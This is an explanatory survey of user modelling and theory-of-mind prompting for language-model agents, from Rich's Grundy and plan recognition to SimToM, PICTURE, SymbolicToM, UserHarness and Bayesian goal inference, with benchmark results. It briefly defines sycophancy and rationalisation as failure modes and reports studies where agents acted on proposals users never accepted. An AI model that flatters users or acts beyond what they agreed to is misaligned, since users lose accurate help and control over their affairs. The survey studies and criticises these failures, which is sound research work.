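# Explicit user models and theory-of-mind prompting in language-model agents

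## What it means for an agent to state a model of its user

A user model is a representation of a person's beliefs, goals, preferences or traits that a computer system uses to choose its actions. Programs have kept user models since the 1970s, at first as tables of traits with numerical values. Developers can now instruct a large language model to describe in ordinary sentences what the user seems to believe, want and value before acting. They often base such instructions on research on theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. The instructions matter most for language-model agents, which control tools such as an email account or a web browser, because an agent that misreads its user may take an action that is hard to undo.

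### One request, two readings

A user tells an email agent to "clean up my inbox before Monday". The inbox holds several hundred newsletters and a handful of unanswered client messages. The user wants the client messages dealt with before the week begins and hardly notices the newsletters. But the request sounds as if it is about the newsletters, because people who ask for a clean-up often want things removed.

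"Clean up" is a surface cue here, meaning a feature of the wording or context that often accompanies a goal but is not enough evidence to infer it. The goal is the outcome the user wants on this occasion, namely that no client is still waiting on Monday morning. A preference is a ranking that holds across occasions, such as preferring short replies to long ones. A value is something the user considers important, perhaps keeping their word to clients, and it determines how much the preferences matter. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) distinguish preferences from goals in the same way in *Action understanding as inverse planning*: general preferences apply across situations, while each situation produces new goals. An agent that knew all of this user's preferences could therefore still delete the wrong things if it did not know the goal.

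A language model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, are the same for every user unless someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on one person's data. Without fine-tuning, the agent can learn about a particular user, including the user's goal, only from its context, the text that the model processes before it responds. This can include the request, the mailbox, the calendar, and sometimes a user profile (a stored summary of the user). General training adds only what people tend to mean by the words in the request, which is why the surface cue influences the agent.

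An explicit user model is a description of the user, written in words or labelled fields, that a person can read, dispute and change. Its basic unit is the mental-state hypothesis, a written, revisable guess about what the user believes, wants or values. A language model may also have an implicit user model, which is information about the user that it draws from the context and encodes in its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text) but that never appears in its output.

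Developers get a model to produce such hypotheses without retraining it by using a user-modelling scaffold, which consists of prompts, tools or memory around the model that make it state and use a user model. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) start from the premise that a useful assistant has to understand more than the surface request. Their scaffold makes the language model track what a person could observe, what the person would then believe, and which action follows from that belief and the person's goal. They tested it on stories followed by questions, so the "user" is a character in a text rather than a real person asking an assistant for help.

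A stated user model often appears inside a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer, but either can exist without the other. An agent can reason through the whole mailbox, sender by sender, without describing the user, and it can keep a user model in a separate file that outlasts the conversation.

Two possible failures are rationalisation and sycophancy. Rationalisation is giving an explanation that fits a choice already made but did not produce it. For example, an agent that would have deleted the user's newsletters anyway might first write that the user wants a tidy start to the week. Sycophancy is agreeing with or affirming the user when the facts or the situation do not warrant it. For example, an agent might assure a user who hopes for a quiet weekend that nothing urgent is waiting, without good reason to believe it.

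### Guessing at users before language models

The practice of storing a guess about the user together with the reasons for it goes back at least to Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*. Elaine Rich built Grundy, a program that recommended novels in the way a librarian might. She did not want it to question people at length, partly because she doubted their answers: she cited experiments by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson which suggest that people report badly on their own thinking. Grundy therefore inferred most of what it stored. (Rich called models built this way "implicit", meaning that the user did not fill them in. Grundy wrote them out in full, so in present terms they are explicit.)

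In Grundy, a stereotype was a cluster of characteristics, each with a value and a confidence rating between 0 and 1000. When certain events triggered a stereotype, such as the user typing a particular word, the program copied the stereotype's predictions into the user's record. The record also listed the stereotypes behind each entry as its justification. When stereotypes disagreed on a numerical trait, the program averaged their values, weighted by their confidence ratings.

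Rich printed one session at length. A new user gave his name as John Greene, and "John" triggered Grundy's stereotype for men, which included a high tolerance for violence and a dislike of romance. Asked to describe himself, he offered "Jewish" among other words, and the program inferred liberal politics and an interest in religion. It suggested *Earth Angels*, a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun, and he said no. Grundy then asked him about its reasons for the suggestion, starting with the least certain. It asked about the depth of the characters, the romance and the politics. His answer to the fourth question showed that he had no interest in the relationship of man to God, and the program corrected that entry. He later accepted Thomas Pynchon's *The Crying of Lot 49*.

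Twenty-three people used Grundy. With the user model switched on, they called 102 of 141 suggestions good (72%); for books that the program drew at random, they called 54 of 114 good (47%). The comparison mixes two effects, because Grundy also used the model to pick which features of a book to mention, while for the random books it mentioned random features. Part of the gain may therefore come from better advertising. Rich did not measure whether anyone enjoyed the books. She also reported that Grundy's stereotypes predicted that ten users would care about the conflict between art and science, and nine did. The tenth had no such interest, although he had triggered three stereotypes that all predicted it. The agreement among stereotypes raised the program's confidence in a wrong prediction, a danger that researchers now look for in language models too.

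Grundy modelled lasting traits. Work on plan recognition, which developed in the same years, tried to infer a person's current goal by using some of their actions to find the plan those actions belonged to. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) offered a psychological theory of how human observers do this. Prompted agents today perform the two operations named in the title of an earlier paper, *Plan Recognition Using a Hypothesize and Revise Paradigm* (Schmidt and Sridharan, 1977).

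Someone asks where the nearest service station is, and the other person replies "It's closed". *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence*, by Perrault, Allen and Cohen, explains that this reply makes sense only if the person replying has inferred that the other wants to use the station. "Two blocks east" would answer the question but mislead the person asking. Similarly, a railway clerk who is asked for a departure time adds the gate. The paper also requires a system to keep its own beliefs separate from those it attributes to the other party. An email agent needs the same separation, because a user who wrongly believes that a colleague has answered the clients might type the same request and mean the newsletters.

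Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, shows that a single action can be consistent with several plans. Suppose that people get guns only to go hunting or to rob banks. An observer who sees someone get a gun can conclude only that one of the two plans is under way. If the same person then goes to a bank, the observer using Kautz's theory infers robbery, because that single plan explains both actions. The person might equally be cashing a cheque on the way to hunt, and if the observer learns that there is no robbery, the theory implies two unrelated plans instead. These conclusions follow by strict deduction, but the designer has to list every possible plan in advance. A language model can propose goals that nobody listed, but its conclusions are not guaranteed to follow from stated assumptions.

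Kautz also uses an older distinction between "intended" recognition, where people shape their actions so that an observer will understand them, and "keyhole" recognition, where the observer only watches. The inbox request involves both. The user meant the sentence for the agent but wasn't trying to communicate anything by leaving mail unanswered, and the unanswered mail is the better evidence.

*The Lumière Project* (1998), by Eric Horvitz, Breese and colleagues at Microsoft Research, described a probabilistic user model for Excel. The model tracked menu use, pauses and undone commands, and continually updated an estimate of what help the user needed. A simplified version had already shipped as the Office Assistant in Office 97. It considered only the user's most recent actions, kept no lasting profile, and did not combine the words of a question with those actions.

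Horvitz then asked when a guess is good enough to act on. LookOut, the system in Horvitz, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, scanned an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability *p* that the user would want to schedule something. Acting has one value if the user has that goal and another if not, and so does doing nothing. Let *B* be what the user gains from a wanted action, and *H* what the user loses from an unwanted one, each compared with inaction. Acting then has the higher expected value whenever

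*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If a mistaken deletion does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, an email agent should delete only when it is more than 90% sure. Horvitz added a third option, asking the user, which is usually better than a wrong action but worse than a right one. With suitable values for these outcomes, this gives two probability thresholds. LookOut waited below the lower one, asked between them, and acted above the upper one.

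The rule protects a user from low-confidence guesses but not from confident wrong ones. LookOut based its confidence on surface cues in the text of messages. It had learned from about 1,000 examples which wording goes with scheduling.

Psychologists meanwhile built formal models of how people infer goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed volunteers animated figures moving through simple mazes and asked what the figures' goals were. Their model assumes that a figure plans more or less efficiently towards its goal. It then uses Bayesian inference to work backwards from the path to the goal, combining how well each possible goal explains the movements with how likely that goal was beforehand. They compared the model with a simpler rule based on low-level motion cues, and took their results as evidence that people's inferences are approximately rational, at least in mazes. The difference between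 following a cue and asking which goal would explain it is what matters for the inbox.

The figures in the 2009 model's mazes could see everything, so the model did not have to represent false beliefs. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the approach to infer beliefs and desires together, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added inference about what the person has perceived.

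### From evidence to revision

These traditions differ in their mathematics, but an explicit user model in a working assistant has to pass through much the same chain in all of them:

evidence about the user → stated hypothesis → action → user's response → revision

Gena's *Mind Modeling* (2026) gives a recent version for robots and conversational agents. In her example, an assistive robot checks in on an elderly person, who hesitates slightly and does not mention the day's medication. The robot should hold three hypotheses, each with a confidence value, instead of recording "low adherence": the person believes they have already taken the medicine, is unsure or has forgotten, or is avoiding the subject. It then asks tentatively whether they have taken it and adjusts the confidence values based on the answer. Gena has not tested the framework, and she warns that such a system may over-interpret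 people and act on beliefs or emotions they never expressed.

For the inbox, the chain might run as follows.

1. The agent has the request, the newsletters, the unanswered client messages and a calendar entry for a client meeting on Monday.
2. It writes down two hypotheses: the user wants fewer messages in the inbox, or the user wants no client left waiting.
3. It drafts replies to the clients, leaves the newsletters where they are, and asks whether to archive them.
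4. The user sends the drafts and ignores the question about newsletters.
5. The agent raises its confidence in the second hypothesis and notes that the newsletters seem not to matter, at least this week.

The fourth step is riskier than it looks. Before building Lumière, Horvitz's team put experts in a separate room, where they watched the screens of volunteers with differing levels of skill in Excel and typed advice that the volunteers thought came from an experimental help system. Even when the advice missed the point, the volunteers often took it seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign of success and sent more of the same advice. Horvitz and colleagues call this false confirmation. An email agent could make the same mistake if it archived the newsletters, received a "thanks" on Sunday evening, and recorded that the user likes an empty inbox.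 The experts in the study improved with practice. They gave less advice and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."), which lets the user reject the assumption about their goal as well as the advice.

### Two questions about the statement

When an agent writes down a hypothesis about its user, it adds a sentence to its output. Any further value depends on whether the statement changes what the agent bases its action on and, separately, whether it is true.

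Suppose the agent writes "The user wants the client messages answered", then deletes the newsletters and stops. The sentence was true but had no effect on what the agent did. If the agent instead writes "The user wants an empty inbox" and therefore archives everything, including client mail, it has acted on a false sentence. A third case is harder to spot. The agent writes the true sentence and answers the clients, but only because their messages carried an "urgent" flag, and it would have answered them whatever it had written. The scaffold appears to be working, but the sentence is a rationalisation, and the agent will leave client messages without the flag unanswered.

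Researchers can test whether a stated user model affects an agent's action by changing one thing at a time. They can edit the stated hypothesis and leave the request alone, or reword the request while the user's goal stays fixed, and see whether the action changes. Testing whether the model is true requires a standard outside the agent, and the obvious one is what the user says. Rich had reasons not to rely on that too heavily. When Grundy's suggestion failed, she had the program ask about specific reasons one at a time, which are easier questions for a person to answer than what they want in general.

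## Prompts that make the model reason from the user's point of view

A user saves a budget spreadsheet in a shared folder called Drafts and goes to lunch. While they are away, a colleague moves it to a folder called Finance. The user comes back and tells an assistant to share Drafts with Priya so she can check the budget. The assistant has the activity log, which lists the move. The user hasn't opened either folder since the morning.

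The spreadsheet is in Finance, but the user thinks it is in Drafts. A language model that answers Finance when asked where the user thinks it is has made the mistake that Qian and colleagues call perspective leakage, which means answering from everything in its context instead of from what the person knows. This mistake can lead an assistant to take the wrong action. If it shares Drafts, as the user asked, Priya gets a folder without the budget. An assistant that correctly identifies the user's belief can infer that they named Drafts only because they think the spreadsheet is there. It can then share the spreadsheet from Finance and tell the user about the move.

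This is an office version of the false-belief task, which psychologists use to test children's theory of mind. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. A perspective-taking prompt instructs a model to work out what a person knows or sees before answering a question about them. Researchers have developed such prompts mostly on stories like the one about Sally and Anne.

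Agents' messages to people also show something close to leakage. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models carry out research and business projects for a scripted requester who could see only the replies. A separate model, shown only what the requester had seen, failed 54% of the 480 replies, mostly because they contained something the requester had no way to interpret. One reply cited "R07", the index number under which the agent had found a paper. The failure rate was 70% for replies that followed three or more rounds of tool use and 48% for replies that followed none.

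When the researchers told the agents, correctly, that the user had seen only the user's own messages and the agent's earlier replies, the failure rate went from 0.52 to 0.50 on the replies used for this test, which is within the margin of error. Adding a list of what the reply must contain, including a definition of every unfamiliar name, brought the rate down to 0.43. A rewrite by a second model brought it down to 0.36.

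### Filtering out what the person does not know

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presented an early remedy called SimToM, which calls the model twice and removes the extra knowledge before asking the question. The method is based on Simulation Theory, the view in cognitive science that people understand someone else by first imagining themselves in the other person's place.

1. The first prompt gives the model the whole story as a sequence of events and asks which of them the person knows about.
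2. The second prompt gives the model only the events from the first answer, followed by the question.

In the spreadsheet example, the first call should keep the events in which the user saves the file, goes to lunch and returns, and drop the one in which the colleague moves the file. The second call then has only one folder to choose from and can't reveal the move, because the move is no longer in its context.

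Wilf and colleagues tested SimToM on two sets of stories, using models that are now old. ToMi fills fixed templates with people, rooms and containers, while BigToM has more natural stories that GPT-4 helped to write. On false-belief questions, SimToM raised GPT-3.5-Turbo from 67.25% to 81% on ToMi and from 41% to 70.5% on BigToM. GPT-4 rose from 25.5% to 87.75% on ToMi but gained only three points on BigToM, where ordinary step-by-step reasoning did slightly better than SimToM. One of the two Llama 2 models lost almost four points on ToMi. In follow-up experiments, when the researchers put both steps into a single prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 58.75% on ToMi and 50.75% on BigToM. When people did the filtering instead, it reached 96% on both, so the model could answer well from a correctly filtered story but had trouble producing one.

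Experiments on a different problem suggest why the second call has to start afresh. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the text omitted race and gender. With race and gender present, GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blind answers by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale. Telling it to answer as it would have without knowing them raised the difference to 9.24. The researchers then added a redacted version of the case to the same conversation and told the model to consider only that version. This removed any measurable race or gender bias but still left the answers 7.25 away from the blind ones. A new copy of the model that receives only the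 redacted text gives the blind answer by construction. Christian and Mazor did not test false beliefs, but their results fit the collapse of the single-prompt SimToM.

A fresh context doesn't help if the filter is wrong. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) inspected GPT-3.5-Turbo's filtering on 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. The model kept events the character did not know about in 18% of the questions and removed events the character did know about in 30%. In one story, a radish is in a crate when Liam leaves, and Owen then moves it to a bottle. The model kept only Liam's arrival and departure, which left out the crate, and then answered that Liam would look in the bottle.

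Their alternative, PICTURE, hides nothing from the model. It prompts the model to state what the character does and does not know, reasoning in free text, and then extracts an answer. A typical output states that Liam does not know about Owen's move. On the same 50 questions, the two kinds of error fell to 2% and 6%. Across three benchmarks, PICTURE beat earlier prompts on false-belief questions by an average of 7.3%. It also helped newer small models that filtering could harm. On BigToM's false-belief questions, Gemma 3 12B scored 75.8% with a plain question, 67.8% with SimToM and 93.1% with PICTURE.

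It is less clear that the stated ignorance causes the improvement. Jeon and Lee also tried replacing the PICTURE instruction on ToMi with other sentences. The real instruction gave 83.5%, a remark about the beautiful weather gave 57.8%, and an instruction to "completely ignore" what the character thinks gave 76.7%. These results suggest that most of the gain comes from mentioning the character's thinking at all, even when telling the model to ignore it.

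PICTURE has an advantage for an assistant because it keeps the user's belief and the truth together, and an assistant needs both to carry out a request. The story benchmarks don't measure this advantage, since Liam's belief is enough to answer where he will look. If SimToM's second call received the request to share Drafts, it would share Drafts, because its input would leave out the move that the user doesn't know about.

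### Tracking beliefs outside the model

Another approach uses a separate program, rather than the model, to track who knows what. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes SymbolicToM, which maintains a set of graphs as it reads a story and applies the same routine to each new sentence. One graph records the true state of the world. Others record what each character believes, and what each character thinks each other character believes. The nodes are people, objects, containers and rooms, and the links between them are relations such as "is in".

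1. It finds the links in the world graph that the sentence contradicts.
2. It has a language model state the resulting situation ("The spreadsheet is in Finance") and turns that into a new link.
3. It identifies the witnesses, who are all the characters connected to the new link in the graph. In these stories that means everyone in the room.
4. It updates the witnesses' graphs, including the graphs of what the witnesses think about one another, and deletes outdated links. Everyone else's graph stays as it was.

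Suppose the question is where the user thinks the colleague believes the spreadsheet is. The program selects the graph of what the user thinks the colleague believes, which still has the spreadsheet in Drafts. It then gives a language model the story sentences that graph is based on and asks where the spreadsheet is, so the model doesn't have to reason about beliefs.

SymbolicToM raised GPT-3's accuracy on ToMi by 38 points, to 92%. Sclar and colleagues also rearranged the stories into three new structures. A version of GPT-3 they had fine-tuned on ToMi scored 98.5% on the original stories but 51%, 68% and 32% on the new ones. GPT-4 scored 58%, 62% and 97% on the new stories without SymbolicToM, and 100% on all three sets with it.

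The method would struggle with the third step in an office. Sclar and colleagues point out that somebody "in the USA" has not witnessed everything that happens there. Similarly, somebody with access to a shared folder has not necessarily seen everything that happens in it. The user in the example has access to both Drafts and Finance, so a tracker that treated access as presence would record that they saw the move. A later version in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* replaces the graphs with two prompts. The model first writes lines that each give a time, agent, belief and evidence, then answers from them.

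### UserHarness: from observation to action

Qian and colleagues extended the record from beliefs to goals and actions. UserHarness, their scaffold, treats a story as a repeating loop:

environment → observation → belief → action → changed environment

For one person *u* at step *t*, four functions define the loop.

- *O*ₜ = Ω(*E*ₜ, *u*). The environment *E* contains everything that is true, and Ω picks out the part that *u* can observe.
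- *B*ₜ = Γ(*B*ₜ₋₁, *O*ₜ). The new belief depends on the old belief and the observation, through a fixed set of rules.
- *A*ₜ = π(*G*, *B*ₜ). The action depends on the person's goal *G* and their belief.
- *E*ₜ₊₁ = T(*E*ₜ, *A*ₜ). The action changes the environment, as can other events in the story.

The design prevents leakage by leaving *E* out of the formulas for belief and action, so the truth can influence what a person thinks or does only through what they observe. The belief *B* may also include beliefs about what other people believe.

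The rules inside Γ are mostly common sense. A change updates a person's belief only if they observe it. People who watch an event together can each believe that the others saw it. A message updates the beliefs of only those who receive it, and events involving unrelated objects don't change anyone's beliefs. A further rule, which governs π, is that people act on what they believe and want, even when the belief is false.

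In the spreadsheet case, the user sees the file in Drafts and believes it is there. The colleague's move changes *E* but adds nothing to the user's *O*, so in *B* the file is still in Drafts. The user wants Priya to see the budget, so the sensible action given that belief is to ask for Drafts to be shared. The trace, τ, is the full sequence of environments, observations, beliefs and actions.

UserHarness then checks each option of a multiple-choice question against the trace and selects the option *y* that maximises Consistent(*y*, τ, *q*), where *q* is the question. If the question is where the user will look for the spreadsheet, "in Drafts" is consistent with the trace, but "in Finance" is not, because it requires knowledge of a move the user never saw.

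The language model has a limited role. It translates the story into facts that the rules can use and checks the finished proof for contradictions. It produces an answer itself only when the rules yield no proof, and even then under the same constraints. When the researchers let the models replace any proof they rejected, average accuracy fell for every model in that test, because many of the rejected proofs were correct.

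### What the scores consist of

The evaluation covers 15,900 questions from five benchmarks: ToMi, BigToM, Hi-ToM, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. Hi-ToM nests beliefs up to four levels deep. MMToM-QA describes someone searching a home, with questions about what that person believes or wants. In MuMA-ToM, one character tells another where something is, and the model has to judge, for instance, whether the speaker means to help or hinder. The main measure, macro accuracy, is the unweighted average of the five scores, so MMToM-QA's 600 questions count as much as ToMi's 12,000.

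UserHarness scored 95.94% with Claude Opus. Its closest published competitor, AutoToM, which infers mental states from actions, scored 82.43% with the older GPT-4o, and SimToM scored 65.41%. SymbolicToM had results for only two of the benchmarks, 98.6% on ToMi and 44.5% on Hi-ToM.

The more informative baseline is the "ledger" prompt, which gives the model much the same vocabulary and rules as UserHarness but leaves it to keep the record in its own reasoning text. GPT-5.4 scored 77.72% with this prompt, compared with 72.61% when asked the question directly and 95.64% inside UserHarness. GPT-OSS-120B scored 78.42% with no scaffold, the best result of any model asked directly and slightly better than GPT-5.4 with the ledger prompt.

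Some weaker models did worse with the ledger than without it. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 50.73% to 37.58%, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 51.90% to 37.78%. Llama improved from 74.42% to 92.17% on BigToM but dropped from 52.48% to 11.24% on ToMi. Some of the loss may come from formatting mistakes rather than bad reasoning about beliefs. The scoring program counted any answer in the wrong format as an error, and a small model has more chances to make a formatting mistake when it has to write a long ledger.

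Qian and colleagues also ran a version of UserHarness that uses no language model. Hand-written rules parse the stories, update the beliefs and pick the answers. The table compares this version with GPT-5.4.

| Benchmark | Rules only, no model | GPT-5.4, plain question | GPT-5.4, ledger prompt | GPT-5.4, UserHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 100.00 | 79.72 | 85.72 | 100.00 |
| BigToM | 6.75 | 86.92 | 98.25 | 97.67 |
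| MMToM-QA | 91.33 | 48.67 | 62.83 | 97.83 |
| MuMA-ToM | 93.67 | 75.67 | 64.78 | 95.89 |
| Hi-ToM | 86.42 | 72.08 | 77.00 | 86.83 |
| Macro accuracy | 75.63 | 72.61 | 77.72 | 95.64 |

On four of the five benchmarks, the rules alone beat GPT-5.4 with either prompt and come within seven points of the full system. The researchers refined the rules by looking at the test questions but not the answers, and they acknowledge that the rules may exploit regularities in the data. They also suggest that such benchmarks may overestimate models' theory of mind.

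The paper's appendix shows how closely the rules fit each benchmark. For ToMi, they track entrances, exits and movements of objects. For MMToM-QA, if a character looks in a container and keeps searching, the rules imply that the target wasn't there. For MuMA-ToM, a message that sends the listener towards the object counts as helping and one that sends them away counts as hindering, with the two reversed when the question is about the least likely intention. Qian and colleagues describe these benchmark-specific rules as interface specifications, not as tuning to particular answers. That description is fair in that the rules contain no answers, but somebody had to study each set of stories and decide in advance what kinds of event could occur in it, much as Kautz's designer had to list every plan.

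BigToM is the exception. Its stories are closer to ordinary prose, so the hand-written rules fail almost completely and the language model has to do the interpreting. It is also the only benchmark where UserHarness, the full scaffold, scores lower than the ledger prompt, and this holds for all eight models tested both ways. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 92.17% with the ledger and 82.83% with UserHarness. The ledger prompt may have had an advantage, since several of its rules cover the kinds of obstacles and preconditions that are central to BigToM's stories. Still, the large average gain comes from the other four benchmarks, whose stories are regular enough for a hand-written program to interpret, and what an assistant's users write is more likely to resemble BigToM.

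### Users whose beliefs nobody narrates

The main scores also say little about whether the traces are right, because they count only the final choice. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, had models list what each character in a short story believes and then classify every belief, including whether it was private, shared or public. The models recovered the facts of a story more reliably than they recovered who knew them. Even when they received the correct list of beliefs, they classified access to knowledge correctly only 56% to 75% of the time. Some models answered every question about a story correctly while recording that a character knew of an event that had happened in their absence. An assistant that saved such a record could use it again later, on a question where the error matters. (The reference answers came largely from another language model, which the researchers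 validated against human annotations of 21 stories.)

Success on false-belief questions also doesn't require a model to understand minds in any special way. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found a group of attention heads (components that carry information between parts of a text) in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that track whether a representation has diverged from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared when the representation was a photograph and nobody's perspective was involved. The researchers leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs. Detecting outdated information in general would be enough for the spreadsheet, where the user's belief is out of date.

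However, people often guess about changes they haven't seen. In one ToMi template, Ethan sees an object in a basket in the front yard and then goes into the kitchen, and Oliver moves the object to another container. The benchmark's answer is that Ethan still thinks it is in the basket. Sclar and colleagues gave this story to 20 people. When the object was a hat and the container a box, 80% agreed with the benchmark. When the object was an apple and the container a pantry, only 20% did, presumably because a pantry is likely to be in the kitchen, where Ethan now is. Similarly, a user who knows that the finance team files all budgets on Fridays may expect a budget to have been moved without having seen it happen. A rule that beliefs change only when people observe a change would then give the wrong answer.

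A story's narrator also reports who was in the room and who noticed what. An assistant's log may show that a notification about the move reached the user's phone, but not whether the user read it. Wilf and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried SimToM on 30 questions about real blog posts and similar texts. These texts had no all-knowing narrator whose extra facts the model could delete, so the model had to infer what the person knew. It sometimes inferred well but often made things up, and in one case it based a detailed perspective on a premise that appeared nowhere in the text.

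A user may receive a proposal without agreeing to it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an assistant that proposes to decline future sales pitches without asking. In one conversation the user agrees, and in another the user changes the subject. The assistant may decline the next pitch without asking only if the user agreed. When the researchers gave agents fuller information about the user, the agents could become more likely to act on proposals the user had never acknowledged. UserHarness has a rule for determining who receives a message, but it would need another for determining whether they accepted it.

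Unlike a character in a story, a live user can correct the assistant, but this helps only if the assistant uses the correction. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI partner to arrange patterned pieces. When the two had no shared view, the AI often failed to clarify its instructions when asked or to update its assumptions when corrected. When one participant asked whether they had placed a piece correctly, the AI replied that it could not see their progress and continued guiding them.

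Finally, the formula for action needs a goal. UserHarness takes the goal from the story, the type of question or the character's behaviour, and narrows it further using the multiple-choice options. Many of its remaining errors on MMToM-QA arise when a character's movements fit more than one goal. The spreadsheet user stated their goal by adding "so that she can check the budget". If they had only asked to share Drafts with Priya, the assistant could have tracked every belief correctly and still not known whether she needed the spreadsheet.

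## Generating, weighing and revising hypotheses about what the user wants

Goals are harder to track than beliefs because people mostly believe what they have seen, but no similar rule links what they have seen to what they want. An agent has to propose several goals, judge how well each would explain the user's behaviour, and keep more than one under consideration until the evidence distinguishes between them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's maze model did this with a fixed list of goals and a formula for scoring them. A language model can do it in ordinary sentences, but it has to come up with both the goals and the scores itself.

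### What goes into a hypothesis

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic wrote and uses in training its Claude models, lists five things Claude should attend to in a request.

- Immediate desires are the outcomes the user is asking for, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from.
- Final goals are the motives behind the request. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them.
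- Background desiderata are standards the user might never think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language.
- Autonomy is the user's right to make their own decisions, including a decision to fix the bug in a way Claude disagrees with.
- Wellbeing is the user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests.

The first three describe what the user wants, so they belong in a hypothesis. The last two affect how the agent should act on that hypothesis. For example, an email agent could be sure that its user would be happier without newsletters and still have no right to cancel the subscriptions.

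The list has no separate entry for the user's beliefs, but a hypothesis often needs one. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the customer's checking account, which triggers overdraft fees. The customer didn't mention the date or the card, perhaps because they assumed the chatbot already knew.

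A full hypothesis about the inbox might therefore be: "The user wants the inbox cleaned up by Monday so that no client is left waiting. They would not want anything permanently deleted. They believe nobody else has answered these clients, and they care about keeping their word." The request, goal, unstated standard, belief and value in this hypothesis could each be wrong while the others are right.

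Claude's constitution (Askell, Carlsmith et al.) says Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but the constitution also counts unnecessary questions during simple agentic tasks as a fault. To follow both pieces of advice, an agent needs some way to tell how ambiguous a request is.

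### Bayes' rule for goals

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal *g* after some evidence *e*:

P(*g* | *e*) = P(*e* | *g*) · P(*g*) / Σ P(*e* | *g′*) · P(*g′*)

P(*g*) is the prior, the probability of the goal before seeing the evidence. P(*e* | *g*) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the user had that goal. Dividing by the sum over every goal on the list makes the resulting probabilities, called posteriors, add up to one.

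Suppose the email agent considers three goals and then notices that the user has starred six client emails. The last two columns give the value of two possible actions under each goal, on an arbitrary scale where doing nothing is worth 0.

| What the user wants | Prior | Likelihood of the stars | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Deleting newsletters | Sorting client mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
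| Fewer newsletters | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 10 | 0 |
| Client mail answered | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.67 | −8 | 8 |
| More storage | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 2 | 0 |

Based on the words of the request alone, deleting the newsletters has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × (−8) + 0.2 × 2 = 3.0 and sorting the client mail has an expected value of 2.4, so the agent would choose deletion. With the posteriors, which take the stars into account, deletion falls to −3.2 and sorting rises to 5.3, so the agent would sort the client mail instead.

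The agent can choose sorting over deletion without knowing that the likelihood of the stars under the client goal is 0.6. If the other numbers stay the same, sorting is better as long as that likelihood is above about 0.12. The agent does need to be right that users who want client mail answered are noticeably more likely to star it.

The agent can use the same numbers to calculate the value of asking the user a question. If the user answered fully and truthfully before the agent saw the stars, the agent could pick the better action under each goal, which would raise its expected value from 3.0 to 7.8. After the agent has seen the stars, an answer would raise it only from 5.3 to 7.5, so this evidence more than halves the value of asking. If the burden of the interruption on the user outweighs the remaining gain, the agent should go ahead without asking.

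### Language models that guess and score

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) presents Thought-Tracing, a scaffold that follows one person through a text. Its structure is based on sequential Monte Carlo, a family of statistical methods that track a changing situation with a small set of weighted guesses.

1. A language model separates the person's actions from the other events and notes what the person perceived.
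2. It writes four hypotheses about the person's mental state, which start with equal weights.
3. At each new step in the story, it updates the text of every hypothesis.
4. When the person acts, it rates how likely that action was under each hypothesis, choosing from six options between "very likely (around 90%)" and "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program converts the ratings to weights that add up to one.
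5. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program draws four new ones in proportion to the weights, which copies strong hypotheses and drops weak ones. If the four have become too similar, the model paraphrases them.
6. The model summarises the weighted hypotheses for each step.

The researchers then gave the story and these summaries to a language model and asked it questions. On MMToM-QA, the benchmark about someone searching a home, the summaries made all four models better at questions about beliefs but worse at questions about goals. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 50.0% to 59.8% on beliefs and fell from 42.9% to 27.6% on goals. When the models also reasoned step by step, three of the four did better on goals than they had with a plain question, but Llama still did worse.

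Kim and colleagues read through the errors and found a common cause. The models were relying on how often the story mentioned an object. If the person in the story kept coming across the same object without touching it, the models tended to guess that the person was looking for it. But someone who sees an object and keeps searching probably wants something else. An email agent could make the same mistake with a user who scrolls past hundreds of newsletters every day, since the newsletters would fill the agent's log.

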